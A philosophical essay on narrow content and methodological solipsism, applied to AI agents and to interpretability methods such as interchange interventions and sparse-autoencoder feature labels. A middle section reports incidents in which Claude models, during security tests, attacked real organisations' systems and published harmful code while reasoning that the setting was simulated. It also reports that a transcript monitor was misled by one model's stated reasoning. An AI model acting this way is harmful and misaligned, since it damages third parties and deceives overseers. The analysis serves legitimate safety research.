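Some philosophers thought that wide behavior needs wide states to explain it. Christopher Peacocke, for example, argued that psychologists can explain how people come to be in states about their surroundings only in terms of other such states. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) denies this.

Egan adapted a thought experiment about the "visex", a component of the visual system that computes how far away things are from the difference between the two eyes' images. Another creature has a physically identical component, the "audex", in its auditory system, where it computes some property of sounds. Swapping the two components would not change either creature's behavior, because both compute the same mathematical function. Computing that function amounts to measuring depth when the component is in a visual system and light travels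 as it does here. If light followed bent paths, the visex would produce the same numbers, but they would no longer measure depth. Egan thought such a case might be real. The first filter in Marr's theory computes a curve-smoothing function, and she considered it likely that each of the senses has a device that does the same.

To explain how an animal sees depth, then, we need a narrow description of the mechanism and some facts about where the mechanism is. Egan allowed theorists to add that its states represent depth, but on her view this content is not part of what makes them the states they are. She argued that describing the mechanism separately from its surroundings lets us work out how the same mechanism would behave somewhere else. Physicists similarly explain the movement of a body on a slope by combining several factors that they can specify independently. Egan concluded that people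 who favor narrow states don't have to invent narrow descriptions of behavior for those states to explain.

*Content for psychology* applies the same approach to an example of Peacocke's. I see a man in the garden and point at him, and my hand happens to move north. If he had been standing somewhere else, I would have pointed there. Peacocke thought that only a thought about the man could explain this. The chapter instead explains it by saying that my experience represents a person in a certain direction from me, that I want to draw your attention to that person, and that the man causes the experience. The explanation stays the same if his identical twin is in the garden instead. If I am hallucinating, we drop the claim that the man causes the experience.

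The reply works, but it isn't solipsism, because anyone who explains why my hand moved toward *that man* has to mention him, just as the locksmith had to mention the lock.

### The same run in a test and on a live system

Two runs of an agent can be internal duplicates, just like the two runs about the pharmacy on Mill Road. Suppose a company tests whether an agent will delete files it should leave alone, using a simulation in which software sends back the text that a real computer would send. Later, a customer gives an agent with the same weights the same instructions on a real computer. If the random numbers match and the real computer sends back exactly the text that the simulated one did, the two runs are duplicates. But the agent deleted a real file on the customer's computer, whereas the test had no file to delete, just as Winograd's program had no blocks to stack.

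Egan's treatment fits this case well. The weights, the context and the random numbers explain why the agent wrote the command in both runs. To explain the deletion, we only need to add that one of the commands reached a real disk. We may also want to say that "this file" referred to something in one run and to nothing in the other, but this doesn't help explain the deletion.

The two runs stay duplicates only as long as the live system and the simulation return the same text. A test designer can't reproduce every detail of a real system. Once the live system returns something the simulation would not have, the contexts differ, and any later difference in behavior may have an ordinary internal cause.

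### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. The tests were security exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret text on a fictional organization's machine. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected to the internet. In six runs, they gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

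Three models were responsible, and their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, differed on whether their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each run it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Earlier, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When automated scanners installed the code, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

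The third, an unreleased research model, treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one of them was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own conduct. The models had been asked to break into fictional systems and mistook real systems for fictional ones. This explanation attributes their behavior to a false belief and much of the blame to the people who misinformed them.

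Anthropic soon had doubts about this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, added two faults in the models themselves: recklessness, and motivated reasoning about whether the setting was real. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models had realized they were on the real internet.

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had based its July account on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. It now wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". In its revised view, the models were biased toward concluding that the setting was simulated, and kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

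Anthropic's own tests suggest that the incidents were not cases of internal duplicates. Its researchers took each piece of text that the outside systems had sent to Mythos 5 and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be evidence of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. For the research model, during the stretch in which it tried to work out whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% for the fresh copies and 31% for the model in the incident.

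Signs of reality had therefore entered the context, and the models could recognize them. A sealed simulation of the same exercise would probably not have produced the same text, so the runs would have diverged. The evidence was mixed, however. The research model noticed that some replies arrived too fast for a real connection. Anthropic had also pointed out in July that designers of security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself clear evidence that a model has left the test.

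The change of explanation matters for the dispute about solipsism. The explanation that the model falsely believed the target was fictional can be correct only if the target was real. The explanation that it read the evidence in a biased way doesn't depend on that fact, or not in the same way. Anthropic found the bias by comparing how a model judged some text in the middle of a task with how it judged the same text on its own. If someone had run the exercise on a perfect copy of the internet, the model's conclusion would have been true, but the comparison would have shown the same bias.

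Something close to this happened when Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, and only after writing that their environment was simulated. This was true, which is one reason Anthropic was cautious about what the results imply for live systems. Anthropic also noted that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

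These "severely harmful actions" took place in simulations and harmed nobody. Anthropic counted breaking into a third party's system as one of them, though the third party didn't exist. Such a description covers more than the tokens a model produced, because it includes what they would have done if the setting had been real, but it doesn't imply that any damage occurred. We describe people in this way too. According to *Content for psychology*, you can't mine gold unless gold gets mined, but you could prospect for gold in a world that had none. Safety testers need descriptions of this kind because they use simulations to learn what a model would do in real settings.

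A description that depends on the setting is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated, and flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and replies, the monitor flagged about 50%.

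### Changing the evidence but not the world

We can also hold the outside world fixed and change what a model takes its situation to be. Anthropic's researchers did this by editing the text a model had read or the reasoning it had written, then restarting it from chosen points in the transcripts. When a restarted run went on for several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies. The models were not connected to any real organization, however realistic the edited text looked.

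The clearest result came from rerunning the research model from the point where it had originally recognized a real company and stopped. Without edits, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had taken some encouragement from its most recent model stopping by itself, but this result suggests that the stop was partly luck. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. When they instead inserted a sentence at the start of its reasoning, the model backed off every time if the sentence stated that the setting was real, never if it stated that the setting was a simulation, and 14% of the time if the sentence was neutral.

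We would expect this from Fodor's argument about the umbrella. A model can follow the rule "stop if the target is real" only by acting on some internal sign that the target is real. In the reruns the target was no longer a live system, so the sign was misleading, but the model still stopped.

Mythos 5 is harder to fit into this picture. The researchers added further signs that the setting was real just before the model committed to publishing the harmful code. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". It dropped its original plan only when the text included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of reruns,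 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Whether Opus 4.7 acted against the target depended more on permission than on whether the target was real. When the researchers gave it a registration record showing that the target was a business several years old, it acted against the target in about 67% of the reruns, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This is consistent with what the model wrote during the incident, when it took the company to be both real and part of the exercise.

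A model's statements about whether its setting is real are an uncertain guide to the internal states that control its behavior. A sentence about the setting was enough to change the research model's behavior, but Mythos 5's behavior stayed the same even when its statements changed a great deal. A narrow explanation has to identify the states that control the behavior, which may not be the ones the model reports.

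The edits could not identify those states, because the researchers changed only text, and new text changes a model's activations in many ways at once. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into sentences. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool's sentences indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence, because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated. Even accurate translations would not show whether the model's actions depended on the translated states. To find out, researchers would have to alter those states directly and see whether the model acts differently.

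## What can interpretability explain from internal roles alone?

Researchers can alter a language model's internal states directly while it runs, which biologists can rarely do with a brain. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that neural networks, though often called black boxes, are "completely closed and controlled systems" in which a researcher can observe and alter every number.

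Mechanistic interpretability uses this access. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for explaining what neural networks do by their internal representations and computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to trace the causes of an output step by step, refer to things that really exist in the network, and be open to refutation. The explanation must also take the network "in isolation" and account only for the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. It therefore excludes the surrounding system, which includes the software that picks tokens, runs searches and carries out commands.

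Explaining a model by its internal roles alone is methodological solipsism in practice. It is stricter than Fodor's version because it excludes the sampling step and the tools as well as the outside world. This approach can explain why a model made a deletion command probable, but not why a file disappeared. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit, writing that models may think but "only systems behave". They also regard the focus on models as a historical accident, since researchers could study the mechanisms of whole systems too.

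### Swapping one internal state for another

Geiger and colleagues explain their method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, X, Y and Z. Suppose we know that its sums are right but not how it gets them. It might add X and Y, keep the result somewhere, and then add Z. We can write this guess down as a small algorithm with a variable S for the intermediate sum. Then we pick a place in the network that might hold S, such as a group of units in one layer, and test it with an interchange intervention:

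1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the chosen place. If the guess is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6. This time, overwrite the activations at the chosen place with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network carry on as usual.
3. Make the same change to the algorithm. With S set to 9, the input (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12. Compare this with the network's answer.

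If the network's answer also changes from 6 to 12, the state at the chosen place seems to play the role of X + Y. But one swap is not enough to show this. Here, a state that held Y + Z would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The answers are the same because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than the matching number in (1, 2, 3). We need another input to tell X + Y from Y + Z. The table gives the expected answer on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from each of two other inputs.

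| If the state holds | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 14 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 12 |
| X + Z | 12 | 10 |
| X alone | 9 | 9 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the algorithm and the network to agree on every pair of inputs, which for three single digits means a million pairs. They would also test the place that is supposed to hold Z. If every swap agrees, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: it leaves out most of the network's detail but still gives the right result for every change to its own variables. For larger models and longer inputs, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the algorithm and the network agree.

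If swapping an internal state changes the model's answer, that is better evidence that the network uses the state than a successful probe would be. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses that information. A swap changes the answer only if the rest of the network responds to the state.

The test doesn't depend on what the numbers count, such as apples in three baskets or people in three rooms. Even if we read every numeral as twice its usual value, the network would still add correctly and every swap would have the same result, because doubling three numbers doubles their sum. The test requires only a convention that pairs the network's tokens with the algorithm's symbols, so it satisfies Fodor's formality condition.

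### Predicting a model's answers

The method also works, to some extent, on networks that process language. Geiger and colleagues studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, a language model, got 88% right on a hard set of examples, while a simpler network got 46%. Swaps indicated that BERT partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm for the task, comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. The simpler network showed no such structure, which is some reason to think the structure helped BERT succeed.

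Most newer studies look for circuits. A circuit is the set of network parts that together produce some behavior, along with the causal connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why researchers need circuits as well as features, the individual properties they find in activations. A list of features describes each set of activations separately, but many behaviors arise from interactions between components in different layers.

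In one well-studied task, a model completes a sentence by naming the person who receives something. For example, a sentence introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and then continues "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. If we take this variable's value from a sentence in which the giver was named first and put it into the model's run on the Juana and Kristi sentence, the algorithm predicts that the model will answer "Kristi".

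They ran such swaps on Pythia, a family of open language models that includes copies saved during training. The largest model they used has 410 million weights and became good at the task after about 3,000 training steps. When they looked for the variable with a simple kind of mapping, the match between algorithm and model improved roughly as the model's accuracy did and was close to perfect at the end of training. The algorithm predicts which name the model will produce, even under changes that no ordinary prompt would cause, and its predictions don't depend on whether Juana and Kristi exist.

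*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) attempts a more detailed prediction. Suppose a prompt lists what several guests ordered and then asks who ordered the soup. A model might find the name by its position in the list, by the associated word "soup", or by a direct pointer to the name. The study used pairs of prompts in which these three mechanisms lead to different names, and carried out 150 swaps for each combination of the three positions. From the results, it built a formula that predicts the model's scores for all the candidate names by combining the mechanisms, with weights that depend on where the name is in the list. It compared this formula with the prevailing view that only position matters, and with versions that lacked one or more of the mechanisms. Every term in the formula refers to the prompt or the model's internals.

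In all these tasks, the prompt determines the right answer. Three digits have the same sum wherever the network runs, and the story about the mango leaves only one person to give it to. So a researcher can explain both why an answer is correct and why the model gave it without looking beyond the text. The question about the museum that closes on Mondays is different, because it does not determine whether the museum is open.

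### One network, thousands of explanations

Even when a set of swaps succeeds, a different algorithm might fit the network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations.

Their main example is a computation of "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs often works this way. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Another is to check whether only the first is up, then whether only the second is up, and answer yes if either holds.

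Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to do this, then searched for explanations in two ways. They first ran every part of the network that could work as a circuit on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of which logical step each unit performed. The researchers then started from just two algorithms and looked for places in the network where the steps might happen. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways of fitting them to the network. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or put the same steps in different places.

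The problem got worse with size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list all the explanations for a large network. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

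Looking outside the network to what its states refer to can't tell us which of these algorithms it is running. They all give the same answer for every position of the switches, so facts about the lamp are equally compatible with each of them.

Whether we need to choose between explanations that pass the same tests depends on what we want from them. If researchers want to predict or control the network, any of these explanations may be enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But if an explanation is supposed to tell us which steps the network really takes, the swap test is too weak. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related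 point that even if an algorithm and a network agree under all the corresponding changes, we may still not know where in the network each variable is.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In the worked example, one group of units held one variable. Trained networks usually spread information over many units, and each unit helps represent several things. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers in which, they hope, certain entries correspond to one variable. They swap those entries, reverse the map to recover activations, and let the network continue. An automatic search adjusts the map until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

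Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Linear maps can rotate or stretch the space of activations but cannot bend it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, so finding a fit is uninformative. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and that for every possible answer, some setting of the layer produces it. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variable itself and choose activations that make the network give the required answer, so the fit may reflect the map's computation rather than the network's.

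The proof covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments went further. With a flexible map, untrained Pythia models with random weights agreed with the mango algorithm in 100% of swaps. The map also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned to pick the right name.

Putnam and the philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem long before. If we may pair an object's states with a program's steps however we like, almost any object runs almost any program. Chalmers replied that for an object to run a program, its parts must also affect one another the way the program's parts do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because the swap test already includes a causal requirement like Chalmers's.

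Limiting the maps to linear ones helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can produce false matches. One of their examples of a false match comes from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, adding two-digit numbers. When we add 27 and 64 by hand, the last digits add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The hypothesis was that an internal state in the model records whether to carry. They took this state from the sum 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, and put it into the run on 27 + 64. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Swaps like this succeeded with a slightly more flexible linear map than usual.

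But the map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other pushed the answer up or down by ten. To test whether the model needed them, the researchers deleted both, and its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. If somebody connects your doorbell to your kitchen light, ringing the bell turns on the light, but this doesn't show how the house was wired before. The researchers add that networks can sometimes make up for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't need these directions.

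They also found a linguistically implausible match in a Pythia model. Under one linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" and "the woman are".

### What could justify a restriction on the maps?

If some maps are illegitimate, the solipsist needs a reason to exclude them that doesn't depend on what the model's states refer to.

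The usual reason for using only linear maps meets this condition. If a simple map can read some information off a layer, then later layers can probably read it too, so the restriction concerns what the rest of the network could use. But this is only a rule of thumb, since some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map captures. Sutter and colleagues leaned toward linear maps because those maps fitted better as the model learned, but they wrote that they could not formalize this intuition. The deletion test for Llama also stays within the model, since it checks whether the network uses a state when nobody is interfering with it.

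Geiger, Harding and Icard propose instead that a good explanation should also hold for new inputs, because we rarely want to explain only the cases we have already tested. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map fits to it, but they deny that every such claim explains much. Their standard excludes some of the worst matches. A flexible map that Sutter and colleagues trained on the mango task with one set of names mostly failed when they tested it with another set.

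Facts about the world play a small part in this standard. A researcher who finds an algorithm for checking whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers may try it on prices in Turkish lira. She knows that lira is a currency, which gives her reason to expect the algorithm to carry over. However, this knowledge only affects which inputs she tries. She then observes how the network handles the word, and an internal duplicate of the network would handle it the same way wherever it was.

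Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a more direct appeal to the world, which is to decide first, on independent grounds, what a network's states represent, and then allow only the maps that respect this. If what a state represents depends on its surroundings, so will the choice of algorithm. They do not take this option, and they point out that it would need support from something other than control over the network, since even the strangest maps provide that. They do assume that the network's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask only how the states in between get theirs. For the adding network, the convention that pairs tokens with symbols is enough. It is harder to explain how a state comes to have a name like "Golden Gate Bridge".

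Mistakes are harder to describe using internal roles alone. Imagine a network that judges whether two pictures match and is almost always right, but treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm that includes the exception would fit the network better, and on that description the network made no mistake. To say that it did, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. Only the second reason relies on something outside the network.

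### Do internal findings need behavior?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models are starting in the wrong place. Many of these researchers train probes to separate true sentences from false ones and treat what they find as a candidate for belief. Friedman and Duede object that such a state might be something else, such as acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it. We can tell whether she believes it by watching her in other settings. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptances change with what is practically at stake. A probe that has only learned to label sentences can't distinguish the two.

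In a well-known paper, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also described weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through the electric fields they produce. Researchers had stimulated the fish's whole body with electrical signals and mapped its response. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that these wide signals were mainly a form of communication, and that prey produced narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

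Friedman and Duede recommend observing a language model's behavior across many conversations before examining its internals. They cite a study in which models' stated opinions and choices both shifted after the models read documents or debated a question at length. The researchers found these shifts without examining any activations.

The best reply is that this is an argument for testing more inputs, which interpretability researchers can do without giving up internal explanations. Friedman and Duede define a model's environment as the conversation, which a researcher can vary through the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the amount of earlier text the model can see. All of these reach the model as weights or as text. Even the result of a web search, which depends on the world, affects the model only once it appears in the context. Two runs that match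 in all these respects are internal duplicates, so the behavior that Friedman and Duede want to study is mostly narrow behavior.

Belief and acceptance also seem to differ in internal role, that is, in what changes the state and what the state affects. A researcher who has found a candidate state could raise the stakes in the prompt, or add evidence, and measure whether the state changes. She could then swap the state between runs to see whether the model's choices depend on it. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is already a test of behavior, because it succeeds only when the output changes in the predicted way.

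Behavior is not always easier to interpret. In Anthropic's reruns, extra signs that the setting was real greatly changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but hardly changed how often it went ahead. Friedman and Duede themselves warn that models' reports about how they work are often misleading, and that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. In such cases, researchers have a reason to look inside the model.

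They write that internal methods may produce important results, though not the largest part of the story, and their criticism of narrow testing is sound. The alignment map that failed on new names had passed every test that used the old ones. But the fish example supports both sides. Researchers had to watch the fish hunt to know which signals to try, and they then used those signals to find a mechanism inside the fish.

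## Do the labels given to a model's internal states already bring in the world?

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found an internal state in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that they named "Golden Gate Bridge". The bridge is outside the model, so using this name to explain what the model writes seems to break the rule of methodological solipsism. The same goes for other names researchers have given to internal states, such as "latitude". Whether these names do break the rule depends on how researchers arrive at them and what the explanations would lose without them.

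### How a feature gets its name

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts that a model mixes together in its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of one layer using a much larger set of units, nearly all of which have to stay at zero. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million units, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Each unit, which they called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

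To name a feature, Anthropic's researchers started with the texts that activated it most strongly. For feature 31,164,353, essentially all of these mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the name fitted about a thousand of the feature's activations. Finally, they turned the feature up, and Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

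Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that these tests correspond to two kinds of philosophical theory about what a state represents. According to the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so we should look at what activates it. According to the second, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on or talk about, so we should change the state and see what happens.

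Tests of a feature's inputs and tests of its effects do not always agree. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored features separately on each. Features that scored well on inputs were relatively poor at steering what a model wrote, even when they looked relevant to the topic.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found an odder case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The texts that activated one feature most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which a chatbot points out that it is only an AI. Normally, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. The disclaimers disappeared when the feature was turned up to the highest setting, although the label implies that they should have become more common. At a middle setting, the model instead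 wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent.

They also turned this feature down together with two others, labeled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder". Turning down any one of the three left the model's recipes and car repair instructions intact, but when they turned down all three, placeholder text started to replace the content. A strict test for placeholders flagged 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions. Nobody would guess from the three labels that these features affect recipes.

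Even the bridge feature doesn't fit its name exactly. Templeton and colleagues reported that it also responds, more weakly, to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after the strongest ones gives a false sense of security.

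A researcher can discover all of these problems by trying more inputs and settings, without checking anything outside the computer. The labels "Golden Gate Bridge" and "famous landmarks" lead to different predictions about which texts will activate the feature, and testing an internal duplicate of the model would give the same results.

### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in a model's activations and for the thing in the world that it seems to stand for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend using the philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal item that has causes and effects, and its content is what it represents. On a wall map, a pin is a vehicle and the town it marks is its content, so moving the pin changes the map but not the town.

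Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that a state with content represents things as being a certain way, so it is accurate if they are that way. All of a representation's effects come from its vehicle. The adding network from the last section, for example, would run in exactly the same way if its numerals stood for twice their usual values.

A label can therefore be a nickname for the vehicle, a description of the texts that activate it, a description of its effects or a statement of its content. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature they named after sycophancy. Chalmers notes that a model can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so this label may describe how the model behaves rather than what the feature represents. The bridge label is ambiguous too. Anthropic has described the feature as "sensitive to mentions" of the bridge, which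 is a claim about texts. But when it announced the version of Claude that talked about the bridge, it called the feature "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", which sounds like a claim about content.

An autoencoder finds directions in a model first, and researchers label them afterwards. Training a probe requires the right answers in advance, so researchers who want a probe for latitude have to start with a list of places and their true latitudes. These facts about the world help them find the direction, but its causes and effects in the model are the same however they find it.

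Suppose that Twin Earth has its own San Francisco with its own red bridge, and that people there have written exactly the same things about their bridge as people here have written about ours. An AI company there trains a twin of Claude on the same text and ends up with the same weights. Its researchers find the same direction, and the same sentences activate it. When the researchers turn it up, the twin model writes about "the Golden Gate Bridge". They give the direction the same label, but they mean their own bridge.

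The tests cannot distinguish the two labels. The labels refer to different bridges because the researchers who wrote them speak different languages, in the sense that Oscar and Twin Oscar do.

### Can we find content inside the model?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that researchers who look for content inside a model are looking in the wrong place. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit, so the bank lets her watch the calculation. When she points to a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it means, the bank can't tell her.

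Cappelen and Dever compare this to examining coins and banknotes under a microscope to find what makes money valuable. Money has value because of how people use it, so its atoms and threads will not explain that value. They think a network's content likewise depends on its relations to its surroundings and to society, such as the human credit assessments that the bank's network learned from. They build partly on the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to something through a chain of speakers that leads back to its first use. They also think philosophers have tied such theories too closely to human beings. For example, a theory that appeals to our ancestors' need to spot snakes cannot apply to software without changes.

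On this view, the bridge feature and its twin have different contents, and probing could not reveal the difference. This is right if the content is wide, but it matters little for explaining what the model does, as the money analogy itself suggests. Nobody can learn from a coin's metal why it is worth one krone, but its size and weight explain why a vending machine accepts it. If we gave our feature the Twin Earth label by mistake, we would still predict every activation and every word of the reply correctly.

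Cappelen and Dever accept part of this. They write that they have shown how the system's output can mean that Lucie is high risk, but have revealed nothing about the internal reasoning behind it. They are mainly interested in outputs that people act on. For example, a patient whose doctor uses a program to check moles needs to know what its printout means.

Someone could reply that such outputs are only evidence. If a detector blinks when there is a stop sign, we can treat the blink as a reason to expect a stop sign, as we treat smoke as a reason to expect fire, without giving the blink any content. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we are entitled to call the device a stop sign detector. Small changes to a picture, some invisible to people, can make an image classifier fail, which suggests that it was responding to some complicated property that happened to accompany stop signs in the training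 pictures. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a good enough theory of when to rely on such a detector would amount to a theory of content.

This is a fair warning about trusting labels, and the weaker activations of the bridge feature are a mild case of the same problem. But we can address it by testing the detector on more pictures to learn what it reliably responds to. We can know that without knowing what, if anything, it refers to.

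### Egan's gloss

Anyone who looks outside the model for a state's content also has to decide which outside thing the state represents. Photographs of the bridge, people who wrote about it and web pages that Anthropic collected all lie between the bridge and Claude. Frances Egan thinks that nothing in nature determines which item in a chain like this the state represents.

The usual example is a state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap its tongue at flies. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. All three normally occur together. Egan holds that scientists choose the content that suits what they want to explain. They might choose "fly" if they are studying the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" if they are studying how its visual system works.

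In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan separates the theory of such an ability from what she calls an intentional gloss. The theory covers the vehicles, the mathematical function they compute and the steps by which they compute it. It also includes general facts about the surroundings that explain why computing this function is useful there, so it is not solipsistic. The gloss assigns contents to the vehicles. It connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain and makes the process easier to follow.

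She illustrates this with a story about Visua, a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects. A popular textbook describes it as representing edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the same mechanism's states correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. The publisher wants one edition for both planets, so the author invents the word "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth drop sharply because readers now need an appendix to translate edgedows back into edges. Both editions give the same account of how the mechanism works.

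Similarly, we could change the bridge feature's label to "the Golden Gate Bridge or its twin" without changing our predictions about Claude. In principle, we could also replace the label with the number 31,164,353 and make the same predictions, because the weights, the text and the random numbers determine the output.

A researcher who had only the feature's number, without its name, would lose useful information. The name gives her a reason to test the feature on a Greek sentence about the bridge or a photograph of it. The feature responds to both, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. An English sentence, a Greek sentence and a photograph have little in common as strings of numbers, but all three represent the bridge.

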